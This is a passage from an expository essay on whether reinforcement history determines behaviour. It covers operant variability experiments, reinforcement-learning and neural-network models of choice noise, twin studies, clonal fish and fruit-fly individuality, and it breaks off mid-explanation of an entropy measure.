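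In the second experiment, four high-school students pressed 0 or 1 and were scored on ten tests. The tests covered the percentage of zeros, the number of switches between keys, runs of one, two, three, and four to ten identical presses, how evenly the student used pairs of adjacent presses and pairs one press apart, and how much each set resembled the two before it. Without feedback, three students failed all ten tests and the fourth failed eight. With feedback, they needed 848 to 1,771 sets to pass. Neuringer then found that their scores included too many extreme values, which his first comparison had missed. After he added a stricter comparison and feedback on extreme scores, the students needed another 203 to 1,143 sets to pass both comparisons. By then each had pressed the keys well over 100,000 times.

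This is strong evidence that people can learn to remove many of the patterns in their choices, but weaker evidence that the students' choices had become random. Training stopped when a student passed, so the final 60 sets may have been a lucky stretch. In his 2004 review, Neuringer wrote that the students' choices also passed some, but not all, other tests of randomness.

No set of tests could have settled whether the students' choices were random. Neuringer pointed out that a random process can produce any finite sequence, even a million 1s in a row, and that a sequence which passes every test so far may fail the next one. In the second experiment, the students learned to make choices that ten tests could not distinguish from the output of a pseudo-random generator, which is fully determined.

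### Is variability itself reinforced?

Neuringer concluded from these experiments that variability is an operant dimension, meaning a property of behaviour that consequences can raise or lower, like the force or speed of a lever press. He and Greg Jensen describe the process using an urn of coloured balls, where each colour is a possible response. Reinforcement determines which colours are in the urn and in what proportions. The animal then responds as if drawing a ball blindly and putting it back, so knowing the last draw does not help predict the next.

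In *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* (2010), Neuringer and Jensen use this idea to explain why some acts look voluntary. We expect a voluntary act to serve a purpose, which makes it predictable to anyone who knows the purpose, but we also expect that the person could have surprised us. Dice are unpredictable, but nobody thinks they choose how to land. A good tennis player usually hits the ball where the opponent cannot reach it and occasionally does something unexpected, and both habits help to win points. On this theory, an act looks voluntary when its consequences control both what it achieves and how predictable it is.

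They tested the theory by asking people to watch simulated actors make choices on a screen and judge how voluntary the choices seemed. The choices seemed most voluntary when the actors divided them in proportion to the rewards, as in Herrnstein's matching law, and when the actors became more or less variable as the rewards required. These are judgements about appearances. A programmer can write an actor that behaves this way, and philosophers disagree about what more, if anything, a free choice needs.

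Critics accept that lag schedules make behaviour more variable, but they disagree about what the food reinforces. Machado proposed in 1997 that pigeons on a lag schedule might only be learning to change keys a moderate number of times. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks, 140 contain three or four changes of key, while only two contain none. A bird that changes keys about that often, but not always at the same points, will produce many different sequences. Machado tested this by giving food for changes of key without requiring varied sequences, so a bird could have earned all the food by repeating LLRRLLRR. The pigeons still varied a great deal, only slightly less than birds on a lag 25 schedule.

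Barba (2012), in *Operant Variability*, objects to how the experiments measure learning. If an experimenter rewards hard presses, learning is measured by whether presses become harder. On a lag schedule, the experimenter rewards sequences that did not occur in the last few trials, but often reports the U value, which is a different property. For example, a pigeon that rotates through four of the 16 possible four-peck sequences satisfies a lag 3 schedule perfectly but has a U value of only 0.5. Barba suggested giving food only when the running U value is high enough, and knew of nobody who had tried it. The objection is fair, but many of the same studies also report the percentage of sequences that earned food, which does measure whether the birds learned to satisfy the rule.

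In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) make a more ambitious criticism, arguing that variation under a lag schedule results from repeated extinction, the weakening of a response that no longer produces food. A pigeon gets food for some pattern of pecks and repeats it. The repeated pattern earns nothing, so the bird stops repeating it and its behaviour becomes more varied, as usually happens when food stops. One of the new patterns earns food, the bird repeats that one, and the cycle starts again. On this account, food strengthens many particular patterns in turn and doesn't have to strengthen variability itself.

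If they are right, the yoked control leaves out something important, because it equalises the amount of food but not how often the birds find that a recently successful sequence has stopped working. A yoked pigeon that settles on LLLLLLLL still gets food for it now and then, so that sequence never undergoes lasting extinction. Neuringer's own analyses offer some support, because animals on these schedules were more likely to repeat a sequence that had just earned food than one that had not.

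In some lag 5 sessions, pigeons have earned food on every trial, so no extinction took place. Nergaard and Holth reply that extinction could have had its effect earlier in training, and that after long practice at lag 1 and lag 5 pigeons have settled into fixed rotations of sequences. The rotations also suggest that behaviour may start to look random when a rotation becomes too long for the animal to remember. A rotation needs only six sequences to satisfy lag 5, but 51 to satisfy lag 50. In one experiment, pigeons that had settled into rotations at the lower lags showed none at lag 10.

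Both sides also cite an experiment by Morris in which pigeons had to make four pecks in an order different from their last two sequences. The pigeons succeeded on fewer than 32% of trials when they could peck freely, and on about 75% when the keys went dark for two seconds after each peck. Food normally has less effect on responses made longer before it, so Nergaard and Holth count the improvement against the idea that variability is an ordinary operant dimension. Neuringer and Jensen take it as support for a random-like process, because the birds varied more when pauses made their earlier pecks harder to remember. Both explanations are plausible, and the result is not enough to choose between them.

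Nergaard and Holth also criticise the student experiments. The experimenter advised the undergraduates, for example by telling them that they were switching keys too often, and explained each test to the high-school students. The feedback may therefore have worked more as instruction than as reinforcement, which weakens the case that reinforcement produced the change. The students did still learn to do what many psychologists had thought impossible.

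The extinction account explains why a pigeon abandons a sequence, but not which sequence comes next. Something in the bird or its surroundings still has to produce the new patterns, and Nergaard and Holth do not show that anyone could predict them. They claim that finer analysis would reveal more order than the usual statistics do, which may well be true, but how much more is still unknown.

### Mice that stopped going in circles

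In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) tested whether animals would vary their choices when the rewards involved no chance. They marked three places in an open area and rewarded mice for visiting them with a brief electrical stimulation of the brain. A mouse could not get two rewards in a row at the same place, so it had to choose between the other two. At first either choice earned a reward, and the mice mostly ran in a circle, with an occasional U-turn.

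The experimenters then changed the rule. Before each choice, a computer took the mouse's last nine choices, added each of the two possible next ones, and scored the complexity of the two resulting sequences, giving higher scores to sequences with less repetition. The mouse got a reward for choosing the option with the higher score, or either option if the scores were equal. Scores were equal in about half of possible cases, so a mouse choosing at random would succeed 75% of the time (always when the scores were equal, and half the time otherwise). Running in a circle would earn no reward. A mouse that memorised the right long sequence could get a reward every time.

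The 27 mice improved over the first five sessions and then levelled off near 75%. By the last session, the experimenters could not distinguish about two thirds of the sequences from randomly generated ones. A mouse's last turn gave some information about its next turn, but the turn before that added none. A reinforcement-learning model, which simulates how an animal updates the value of each choice from its rewards, fitted the improvement best when the simulated mice remembered few past choices and became more random over time.

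Two comparisons strengthen this interpretation. When the experimenters switched some of the trained mice to random rewards on 75% of visits, the mice kept varying their behaviour as before, although circling would now have earned just as much with less effort. Other mice went straight from the initial training to the random 75% rewards, and they mostly kept circling. As in the pigeons' yoked control, going unrewarded on a quarter of visits was not enough to produce the variation.

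The results are also hard to explain by simple extinction. If a mouse changed direction because its last choice had failed, missing a reward should have made a U-turn more likely. Belkaid and colleagues found no such effect at either the beginning or the end of training under the complexity rule. Extinction could still have gradually weakened the habit of circling over longer stretches. The mice were also not perfectly random, since they made U-turns on only about 30% of choices. An observer who always guessed that a mouse would keep going the same way round would have been right about 70% of the time.

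The reward rule was deterministic, so the variation in the mouse's choices cannot have come from chance in the rewards. It may have come from chance inside the mouse, from a chaotic process, or from unmeasured causes, such as a smell on the floor or the mouse's posture. We cannot tell which of these caused the variation from the choices alone. Some neuroscientists have looked for brain circuits that generate variation.

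Whichever account of the learning is correct, the consequences of past choices changed how variable the animals were, but nobody has shown that those consequences also fixed each choice. In the language of reinforcement learning, an animal's history can determine its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, without determining the next action. Skinner allowed for something similar in a 1935 passage that Neuringer quotes. A rat can press a lever in many ways, and Skinner wrote that the individual presses are "selected at random from the whole class". He meant that the individual presses depend on circumstances other than those that determine the rate of pressing, which is compatible with determinism. An experimenter who has kept a pigeon on lag 50 for weeks can confidently predict that tomorrow's session will include many different sequences, but may have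 almost no idea what the first one will be.

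## Predicting single choices, and repeating the same history

Researchers predict single choices with models that, unlike the matching law, take in rewards one at a time and in order. They usually test these models on bandit tasks, in which a person or an animal chooses between the same few options many times, and each choice brings a reward that depends on the option.

### The delta rule and softmax

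The standard reinforcement-learning model assumes that a person keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option is worth. After choosing an option and getting a reward r, the person updates that option's value by the delta rule:

Q_new = Q + α(r − Q).

The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the amount by which the reward was better or worse than expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the reward. If the estimate for an option is 50, the person gets 70 points from it and α is 0.3, the new estimate is 50 + 0.3 × 20, or 56.

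The order of the rewards affects the final value. With α at 0.3 and a starting value of 50, a reward of 80 followed by one of 20 leaves the value at 47.3, while 20 followed by 80 leaves it at 52.7. In a long series, the latest reward has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. The weights of older rewards continue to shrink towards zero but never reach it.

A second formula, softmax, turns the values into probabilities. The probability of choosing option i is

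P(i) = exp(βQ_i) / Σ_j exp(βQ_j),

where the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how strongly choices follow the values. Suppose that the option now worth 56 has a rival worth 60. If β is 1, the person picks the rival about 98% of the time. If β is 0.1, this falls to 60%, and if β is 0 the choice is a coin toss.

In this model, anyone who has the record of choices and rewards, the starting values and α can calculate the current values exactly. Only the last step, when the person picks, is unpredictable. But researchers estimate β from the choices, so a low β may mean that the person chooses rather randomly, or that the researchers calculated the wrong values and orderly choices therefore look random.

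### Networks that find more order

One way to tell these apart is to look for a better model. Many researchers now use a recurrent neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that carries an internal state from one trial to the next. They adjust the numbers until the network gives high probabilities to the choices that people or animals made, without building in a theory of learning. In an early example, *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), a network predicted choices better than the baseline models, perhaps partly because it could track a long history of rewards and actions.

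Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, did this on a much larger scale, with 862 people and 617,871 trials. On each trial, a person chose one of four pictures and received between 1 and 100 points. The average number of points for each picture drifted over time, and each block of 150 trials had a different schedule. They fitted their models to 690 of the people, used another 86 to choose the models' settings, and tested the models on the remaining 86.

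They compared 48 variants of the classic learning model. The best added four parameters to α and β, including a rate at which values fade and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It scored 60.6% on people it had not been fitted to. A recurrent network scored 68.3%, and random guessing would score 25%.

Eckstein and colleagues describe these scores as the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, but their formula gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the choices the person actually made. A model that gave one of those choices a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. A model that gave each of them a probability of 0.683 would score 68.3%, even though the person always chose the option it rated most likely. The scores are a fair way to compare models, but they do not mean that the network's predictions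 were wrong on 31.7% of trials.

The researchers then replaced parts of the classic model to find out what it was missing. They first let a small network learn any formula for updating a value from the old value and the new reward. The score barely changed, at 60.8%, and the learned formula was almost the same as the delta rule. When the update could also depend on the values of the other pictures, the score rose to 65.4%. When the model had separate memories for past rewards and past actions, it reached 68.3%, level with the unrestricted network. The delta rule was therefore about as good as any rule that keeps only one running value per option, but people's choices depended on more of the past than such a value can hold.

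The classic model missed some patterns that are easy to describe. When people had chosen the same picture twice in a row, they were more likely to choose it again if its points had gone up than if they had gone down. The delta rule predicts the opposite. Starting from 50 with α at 0.3, it gives the picture a value of 58.1 after rewards of 60 and then 70, but 62.3 after 80 and then 70. People also went through all four pictures in turn about twice as often as simulated players that used only running values. A researcher with only the classic model would have attributed these habits to random choice.

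Some of the network's lead may come from detecting differences between players. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, and a network can infer from someone's early choices what sort of player that person is, which the classic model cannot do. They concluded from further analyses that this does not account for their main results, though it may have contributed.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, avoided this problem by fitting a separate network to each animal. Monkeys, rats and mice chose between two actions whose chances of reward occasionally switched without warning. On trials not used for fitting, networks with only one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than any of more than 30 classical models. Some of those models had full knowledge of the task and made ideal use of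 the evidence, so the animals were not simply choosing optimally.

A unit here is one number that the network updates after each trial. For most animals in the two simpler tasks, using more than one or two units didn't improve the predictions. A long reinforcement history may therefore affect an animal's next choice mainly through one or two numbers, at least when the animal has only two options. Predicting people's choices took networks of 5 to 20 units, probably in part because their tasks had more options.

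These networks carry little information from trial to trial, but they have many adjustable parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80, compared with 2 to 10 in a typical classical model, so it needs more data. Ji-An and colleagues found that the networks outperformed the classical models only when they had between 500 and 3,000 trials from each animal. With very little data, the classical models did better. When the researchers first trained a large network on all the animals and then used its probabilities to train a small one for each individual, 350 trials were enough in one of the tasks.

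### Why a better score is not a ceiling

Each improvement of this kind explains some behaviour that had looked like noise. Some of what the best network still fails to predict may also be explainable, because the network's score depends on how much data it had. Eckstein and colleagues found that their network's lead over the classic model grew as they gave both more data. They also tried two more elaborate kinds of network and got similar results, which suggests that their network had found most of the order that networks of this sort could find in these records. But the records contained only choices and points, and video of the players' faces might have improved the predictions further.

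A network can also miss a rule altogether. If a person secretly used a pseudo-random generator to choose pictures, a network trained on the choices would probably score no better than chance.

In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) tested how close networks come to the best possible prediction. They simulated players that followed one of three known rules with a known amount of noise. The network predicted each group's choices better than any model except the rule that had generated them. In similar simulations by Ji-An and colleagues, networks did as well as the true rule. Both results suggest that networks can predict choices about as well as possible, but only for the kinds of rules that the researchers simulated. Ger and colleagues warn against assuming that a network predicts real people's choices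 as well as the unknown true model would.

Ger and colleagues also tried the method on 54 people. A standard learning model predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores less well, either because they chose more noisily or because they followed a rule that the model left out. If they had followed such a rule, a neural network should have improved the predictions more for them than for the others. It improved predictions about equally for everyone, so the researchers provisionally concluded that the lower scorers chose more noisily. But the sessions were about 6 and 18 months apart, so anyone whose strategy changed between sessions would also have looked noisy.

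### Asking the same question twice

Repeating the same situation also lets an experimenter test the leftover variation without finding the right model. If a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, no rule based only on the question can predict both answers.

*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of experiments in which people chose twice between the same two gambles. When the gambles were worth about the same on average, people reversed their choice roughly 25% of the time. Someone who picked a favourite with a fixed probability of 85% each time would reverse about as often, since the chance of picking each gamble once is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%.

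Some of these reversals could reflect a change of preference, because people who make the same choices repeatedly tend to become more cautious. After one group of researchers allowed for this drift, more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent. In another experiment, the trials came in the same order every time, and people were still fairly inconsistent between the 11th and 12th repetitions. Careless key presses cannot explain most of this inconsistency, because they are just as likely when the choice is easy. When one gamble was clearly better than the other (for any sum, it gave a higher chance of getting at least that much), people were inconsistent only about 2% to 5% of the time.

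Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to find the source of noise in people's choices. Participants saw 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three a second, then said which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Each deck favoured stripes of a particular tilt, but the decks overlapped a lot, so a single card was weak evidence. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each card favours each deck and add up the results.

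Noise could arise when people see the cards, when they weigh and add the evidence, or when they choose an answer. Noise in choosing the answer arises only once per sequence, so its variance should not depend on the number of cards. Noise in handling each card adds up, so its variance after n cards should be n times as large as after one. The researchers found that the variability of people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which rules out the final choice as the main source of noise.

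Most of the noise came from weighing and adding the evidence. Poor eyesight could produce the same growth, but only if people needed a difference of about 19 degrees to tell two tilts apart when there were two decks, and 23 degrees when there were three, even though the cards looked the same in both cases. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes asked only about the last card, and people could distinguish tilts that differed by about 2.4 degrees. The researchers estimated that people lost about 30% of the information in each card.

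This still left two explanations. People might consistently use a wrong rule, for example by giving too much weight to strongly tilted cards, or they might apply a rule imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) recommends testing for both, because someone can carry out either a good or a poor strategy inexactly. Repeating the same sequence separates the two kinds of error. Suppose a person's total for a sequence is wrong by b + e, where b is the same every time that sequence appears and e is a fresh error each time. Two runs through the sequence share only b, so the covariance of their errors equals the variance of b. Drugowitsch and colleagues showed people some sequences more than once and found that about two thirds of the noise in handling the evidence was fresh each time.

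They concluded that this sets an upper limit on how predictable human choices can be in uncertain situations. The limit applies to an observer who knows only the cards and the person's usual way of judging them. An observer who could also measure the person's brain as the cards went by might do better.

### Learning noise and choice noise

If people are imprecise when they add up evidence from cards, they may be imprecise when they update the values of options too. Learning noise is random error in this updating. It changes the delta rule to

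Q_new = Q + α(r − Q) + ε,

where ε is a fresh random error on each trial. Choice noise is randomness in picking an action from given values, as in softmax. Either could be the weak spot that Skinner mentioned in the causal chain from experience to action.

In the earlier example, a reward of 70 raises an option's value from 50 to 56 while a rival is worth 60. Someone who follows the delta rule exactly and always picks the higher value will pick the rival. If the update has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the first option beats the rival whenever the error is more than +4, or 0.4 standard deviations, which happens about 34% of the time. The person still always picks the option that seems better, but the random error partly determines which option that is.

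Softmax with exact values and a β of 0.16 also gives the first option a 34% chance, so we cannot tell from this choice alone which kind of noise was at work. Later choices can help. Suppose an error of +9 raises the person's value for the first option from 56 to 65, so they pick it and get 60 points. The delta rule lowers the value to 63.5, which is still above the rival's 60, so the person chooses the same option again. If the noise were in the choice instead, the reward would raise the value from 56 to 57.2, and the person would most likely go back to the rival. The effect of the error fades because each update shrinks it by 30%, starting with the drop from 9 to 6.3.

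Learning noise also makes the values harder for an observer to know. Under the exact delta rule, a complete reinforcement history determines the values. With learning noise, two people with the same history and the same α can end up with different values, so the observer has to infer each person's values from later choices.

Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, found this difference in people's behaviour. They fitted a model with both kinds of noise to the behaviour of people choosing between two options. People with more choice noise switched between the options much more often (a rank correlation of 0.71), while those with more learning noise switched slightly less often (−0.14). Both groups were less accurate. This fits the example, since a wrong value can keep someone on the worse option for several trials.

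In an experiment published in 2019, Wyart and a different group of colleagues measured how much each kind of noise matters. People chose between two options whose rewards changed over time. They often made non-greedy choices, meaning they picked the option that should have had the lower value given the rewards so far. The usual explanation is that people explore by trying the worse option now and then in case it has improved. To test this, the experimenters showed people only the chosen option's reward in one condition (partial feedback) and both rewards in the other (full feedback). With full feedback, people don't need to choose an option to learn its reward.

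Learning noise explained 60.6% of the non-greedy choices with partial feedback and 86.1% with full feedback. In the best model for full feedback, people always chose the option they currently valued more. This model fitted better than one that combined learning noise with softmax. With partial feedback, the model needed both learning noise and softmax, so people probably explored when they could learn something from it.

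These percentages depend on the model. If people follow a regular habit that the delta rule leaves out, such as the preference for rising rewards that Eckstein and colleagues found, the fitted model may count its effects as learning noise. The experimenters therefore replayed some of the reward sequences, without telling the participants, to separate regular habits, which should push the values the same way both times, from random errors. They found that 68.1% of the learning noise was unpredictable variance and 31.9% was systematic bias.

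In the example, if fresh random errors lead the person to pick the first option 34% of the time, the choices on two runs of the same history will agree about 55% of the time (0.34² + 0.66²). If the person picks it because of a fixed habit, the choices will agree every time. One pair of choices reveals almost nothing, but hundreds of pairs can show how much of the deviation repeats.

"Unpredictable" here means unpredictable from the record of rewards and choices. In the same study, the researchers could partly predict trial-to-trial variation in people's learning from their pupil size, or from activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain.

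### Could the noise be useful?

Evolution may have left so much imprecision in human learning because more accurate calculation would need more neurons, energy or time. Sanborn and colleagues propose instead that much of the noise comes from a good method for reasoning under uncertainty. They suggest that people estimate probabilities by mentally sampling possibilities, much as a pollster samples voters, because considering every possibility would take too long.

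Suppose one option is better in 60% of the situations that might arise, and a person imagines five of them at random and chooses the option that is better in most of them. Even if they apply this sensible method correctly, they will pick the worse option about 32% of the time and may choose differently when asked again. Imagining more situations would make their choices more accurate and consistent, but slower.

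Sampling could also explain the pattern of the noise. In many simple models, errors are independent and follow a bell curve, but Sanborn and colleagues report that successive human errors tend to be similar, with occasional large jumps. They argue that people sample locally, so each new possibility they consider is usually close to the last, with an occasional big step. This explains more than sloppy thinking would, but other processes, such as slow changes in attention, can also make successive errors similar, so the pattern alone does not show that people are sampling.

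Some evidence suggests that noise can help an artificial system. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained neural networks to link single symbols to rewarded actions, then tested them on sequences of different symbols without further training. The test was much like the card task. Networks without noise relied on the first symbol and ignored the rest. Networks with random noise in their internal activity combined the symbols and chose correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 92% for the best possible strategy. When the researchers removed the noise after training, the networks did worse.

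This shows that noise can be useful in such networks, but people may be noisy for other reasons. A result from Lee and colleagues fits better with the idea that precision takes effort. When the average rewards kept changing, people's choice noise went up but their learning noise went down, and a second large group showed the same pattern. If learning noise mainly helped people adapt to change, one might expect it to go up when rewards were changing. However, the study measured learning noise relative to the size of the prediction error, so the absolute amount of learning noise need not have fallen.

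Even if the noise is useful, it need not come from irreducible chance. Programmers normally use a pseudo-random generator to draw samples or add noise to a network, and that works well.

### What a replay cannot repeat

An experimenter who replays a sequence of rewards to the same person does not repeat that person's reinforcement history, because the history on the second run includes the whole of the first. Keeping the replay secret makes the person less likely to recognise the sequence, but it does not undo what they learned from the first run.

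Eckstein and colleagues found that, in their model with separate memories, the same number of points led to a lower value early in a block than later. When they gave the model different series of rewards followed by identical ones, the effect of the earlier series took up to several dozen trials to disappear. If people are similar, their first choices after a replay begins will still depend on what came before it.

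With partial feedback, a chance difference in one choice can also give the two runs different histories. Suppose a person picks the left option on trial 10 of the first run and the right option on trial 10 of the second. The same rewards were on offer both times, but the person has now seen different ones and may value the options differently for many trials afterwards. With full feedback, the person sees the same rewards in both runs, but their earlier actions may still differ, and those are part of the history too.

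These problems can bias the result in either direction. If the person has become tired or changed strategy, the runs will differ more, and the experimenter will overestimate the fresh noise. If the person remembers the sequence and repeats the earlier answers, the runs will agree more, and the experimenter will underestimate it. Drugowitsch and colleagues checked for gradual change in the card task. The noise was about as large in the second half of each experiment as in the first, and people who were noisier in one half tended to be noisier in the other. This makes a large change in strategy unlikely, but a person's state can change without changing how noisy their choices are.

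The 68.1% is therefore an estimate of the share of learning noise that does not recur when the same rewards are repeated. It includes any true randomness in the brain, along with lapses of attention, changes of mood and whatever the person learned in between. To get two runs that both start from the beginning, an experimenter needs a second individual who is as similar as possible to the first but has not been through the first run.

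## Animals with the same genes and the same upbringing

Identical twins come closer than any other people to sharing a starting point. They develop from one fertilised egg, so they begin with almost the same DNA, and most grow up in the same home. They still differ in personality, and one may become depressed while the other does not.

### What twin studies leave unexplained

Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the standard model, the variance of a trait (how much people differ in it) has three parts. A comes from genetic differences, C comes from surroundings that make twins in the same home alike, and E is whatever makes identical twins differ. If the total variance is 1, the correlations between twins are

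r_identical = A + C and r_fraternal = A/2 + C.

So A = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal) and E = 1 − r_identical. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, then A is 0.4, C is 0.1 and E is 0.5. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists the assumptions behind these formulas, including that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'.

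*Missing compared to what?* describes a 2015 analysis of studies covering 14,558,903 twin pairs and almost 18,000 traits. Across all traits, genes (A) accounted for 49% of the variation and shared environment (C) for 17%, which leaves 34% for everything else (E). E is larger for personality. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) puts the genetic share at about 30–60% and reports that growing up in the same home usually makes people no more alike, so E accounts for the other 40–70%.

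Researchers calculate E, usually called "nonshared environment", by subtraction. It therefore includes measurement error and developmental noise (chance differences in how a body and brain grow from the same genes in the same conditions), as well as what the name suggests, such as different friends, teachers or accidents. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health* (2025), identical twins' scores for symptoms of depression at age 12 correlated at only 0.28, so E was 0.72. If 30% of the variance in those scores came from error, such as children misreading a question, experience and developmental noise would together account for 42%, and researchers could not tell from the scores how much came from each.

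Researchers can estimate measurement error by measuring each twin more than once, as *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026) did with brain scans. They have no similarly simple way to separate experience from developmental noise, and calling both "environment" obscures the difference. A notice about the 2015 analysis, *Polderman & Posthuma publish largest twin study ever*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that "the remaining 51% is environment". Some of that 51% is certainly measurement error, and some may be developmental noise.

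If experience made up most of E, researchers should have found some of the experiences responsible. Plomin (2022), in *Nonshared environment*, reports that thirty years of searching have found very little. Differences in how parents treat their children explain about 1–2% of the variance once researchers control for genes. In a study of 4,000 twin pairs, parents' reports of many features of their children's surroundings predicted only 0.2% of the nonshared variance in behaviour problems at age 21. In another study, researchers interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from depression, and just one pair blamed a single event, a motorcycle accident.

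Plomin concludes that the nonshared environment may be random. By random he means unpredictable, so this could be true even if every difference between twins had a determining cause. He also allows that thousands of influences, each too small to detect, may contribute. Twin studies cannot settle this because nobody can give two children the same life. Experimenters can come much closer with animals.

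### Split embryos and cloned fish

Klaus Gärtner spent 20 years trying to find out why laboratory animals vary. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28* summarises his results. Using inbred animals, which are nearly identical genetically, did not significantly reduce the range of traits such as body weight, and neither did standardising their care. Moving animals into the wild did not increase it. Gärtner estimated that 70–80% of the range in inbred mice's body weight came from neither genes nor surroundings, and called this the "third component".

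He also made identical mouse twins by splitting embryos at the eight-cell stage (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024, *What makes each of us unique?*). According to Plomin, some pairs developed in the same foster mother and others in separate foster mothers. Twins that shared a womb were no more alike than twins that did not, which suggests that differences between wombs didn't matter much. The comparison would miss conditions that vary within a single womb, such as an embryo's position. The 70–80% figure is also for body weight, and behaviour might be different.

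The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, is better suited to studying behaviour. All Amazon mollies are female. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but the young inherit none of the male's DNA and are clones of their mother. They need no care, so an experimenter can separate them at birth.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, put newborn clones into separate compartments of small tanks. At seven weeks, they released each fish into an open arena on four different days and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They wanted to know how much of the variation came from lasting differences between fish. The usual measure is repeatability:

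R = V_among / (V_among + V_within).

V_among is the variance among individuals' average behaviour, and V_within is the variance of each individual's behaviour around its own average. If V_among is 2 and V_within is 3, repeatability is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. It would be 0 if all the fish had the same average, however much each one varied, and 1 if the fish differed but each did the same thing every time.

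Repeatability was 0.35 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52) in the 31 fish isolated from birth, though Bierbach and colleagues had expected little because the fish had the same genes and nearly the same surroundings. It was also 0.35 in fish that had spent their first week with siblings, and 0.29 in those that had spent four weeks with them, though the researchers had expected time with siblings to affect how different the fish became. The clones varied about as much as fish of a related, non-clonal species had in a similar test.

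The variation within each fish also matters for Skinner's thesis. If genes, history and setting fixed behaviour, and all three had been the same, the fish would have swum equal distances in each test. But they differed from one another, and each fish's distance varied between tests by more than a general change over the four tests could explain. Only the differences between fish count as individuality in a measure of repeatability, so a low value would not have meant that the fish were easy to predict.

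Experience can make fish differ by the time they are seven weeks old, so Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) tracked clones from birth in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*. They put each newborn in its own compartment and photographed it every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks, obtaining complete records for 26 fish. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65. Neither body size nor the identity of the mother explained the differences between fish.

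This does not mean that newborn fish are more individual than the older fish in the earlier study, where repeatability was 0.35. The newborns were compared across hours within one day, and the older fish across tests on separate days. A newborn still upset by the move could have swum unusually all day and looked consistent. But a temporary upset would not explain why speed in the first week predicted speed in the tenth. The difference in speed between fast and slow fish also grew over the ten weeks, and each fish's speed became a better predictor of its speed several weeks later.

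Laskowski and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. An active fish might find more food, for example, and the food might make it more active. Their measurements give this version little support, because body size and growth explained less than 1% of the variation in swimming speed. Other loops remain possible, such as one in which a fish's behaviour causes internal changes that then affect its behaviour.

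### Chance in the wiring of a brain

If the fish already differed at birth, the cause must have acted before they had much chance to learn. One possible cause is developmental noise, and the clearest evidence that it can affect behaviour comes from flies. Leao and colleagues describe a group of neurons in the fly's visual system whose number ranged from 22 to 68. As the brain grows, chance influences which of two regions each neuron connects to. The wiring often differs between the left and right sides of a fly's brain, and the size of this difference predicted how the fly steered when it saw an object. Each fly kept its way of steering over time. When researchers bred from the most extreme flies, the offspring showed the whole range again.

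The two sides of one brain are a useful comparison because they have the same genes and grew at the same time, on the same food, in the same vial, so a difference between them is hard to explain by upbringing.

Genes can also affect how much flies vary without determining how any one fly turns out. Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz (2021), in *Behavior Individuality*, review experiments on flies that tend to turn left or right in a maze. When two flies that usually turn left mate, their offspring turn left about half the time on average. But some strains have many more flies with a strong preference than others, and offspring inherit their strain's level of variation. An observer who knew a fly's genes could predict how much its siblings would vary, but not which way the fly itself would turn.

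### Flies in a maze, with and without shocks

These differences existed before testing began. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) asked whether genetically identical animals develop new differences when they learn. They tested 64 flies from each of 88 wild-type fruit fly strains, which had been inbred until the members of each strain were nearly identical genetically.

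Each fly had its own Y-shaped maze, with one arm lit green and the other two blue. The flies explored for the first three minutes. For the next 20 minutes, half of them received a mild shock through the floor whenever they were in the green arm, and the other half received no shocks. The apparatus held 64 mazes, so shocked and unshocked flies of the same strain could do the task at the same time. Cameras recorded 497,450 decisions to move from one arm to another.

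On average, the shocks made flies avoid the green arm. Shocked flies spent 23.3% of their time there, compared with 29.9% for the others, and 87.5% of the strains shifted in that direction. Two mutant strains, one with poor memory and the other with poor sight, hardly changed.

Manna and colleagues were more interested in how flies of one strain differed from each other. Developmental noise and small differences in rearing should already have spread the flies out, in both groups alike. The researchers therefore wanted a measure that depended only on the shape of a group's distribution, not on its average or range. They call this residual individuality. They divide the range of one group, from the fly that spent the least time in the green arm to the one that spent the most, into ten equal bins. The score is the entropy of the proportions p_i of flies in each bin i.

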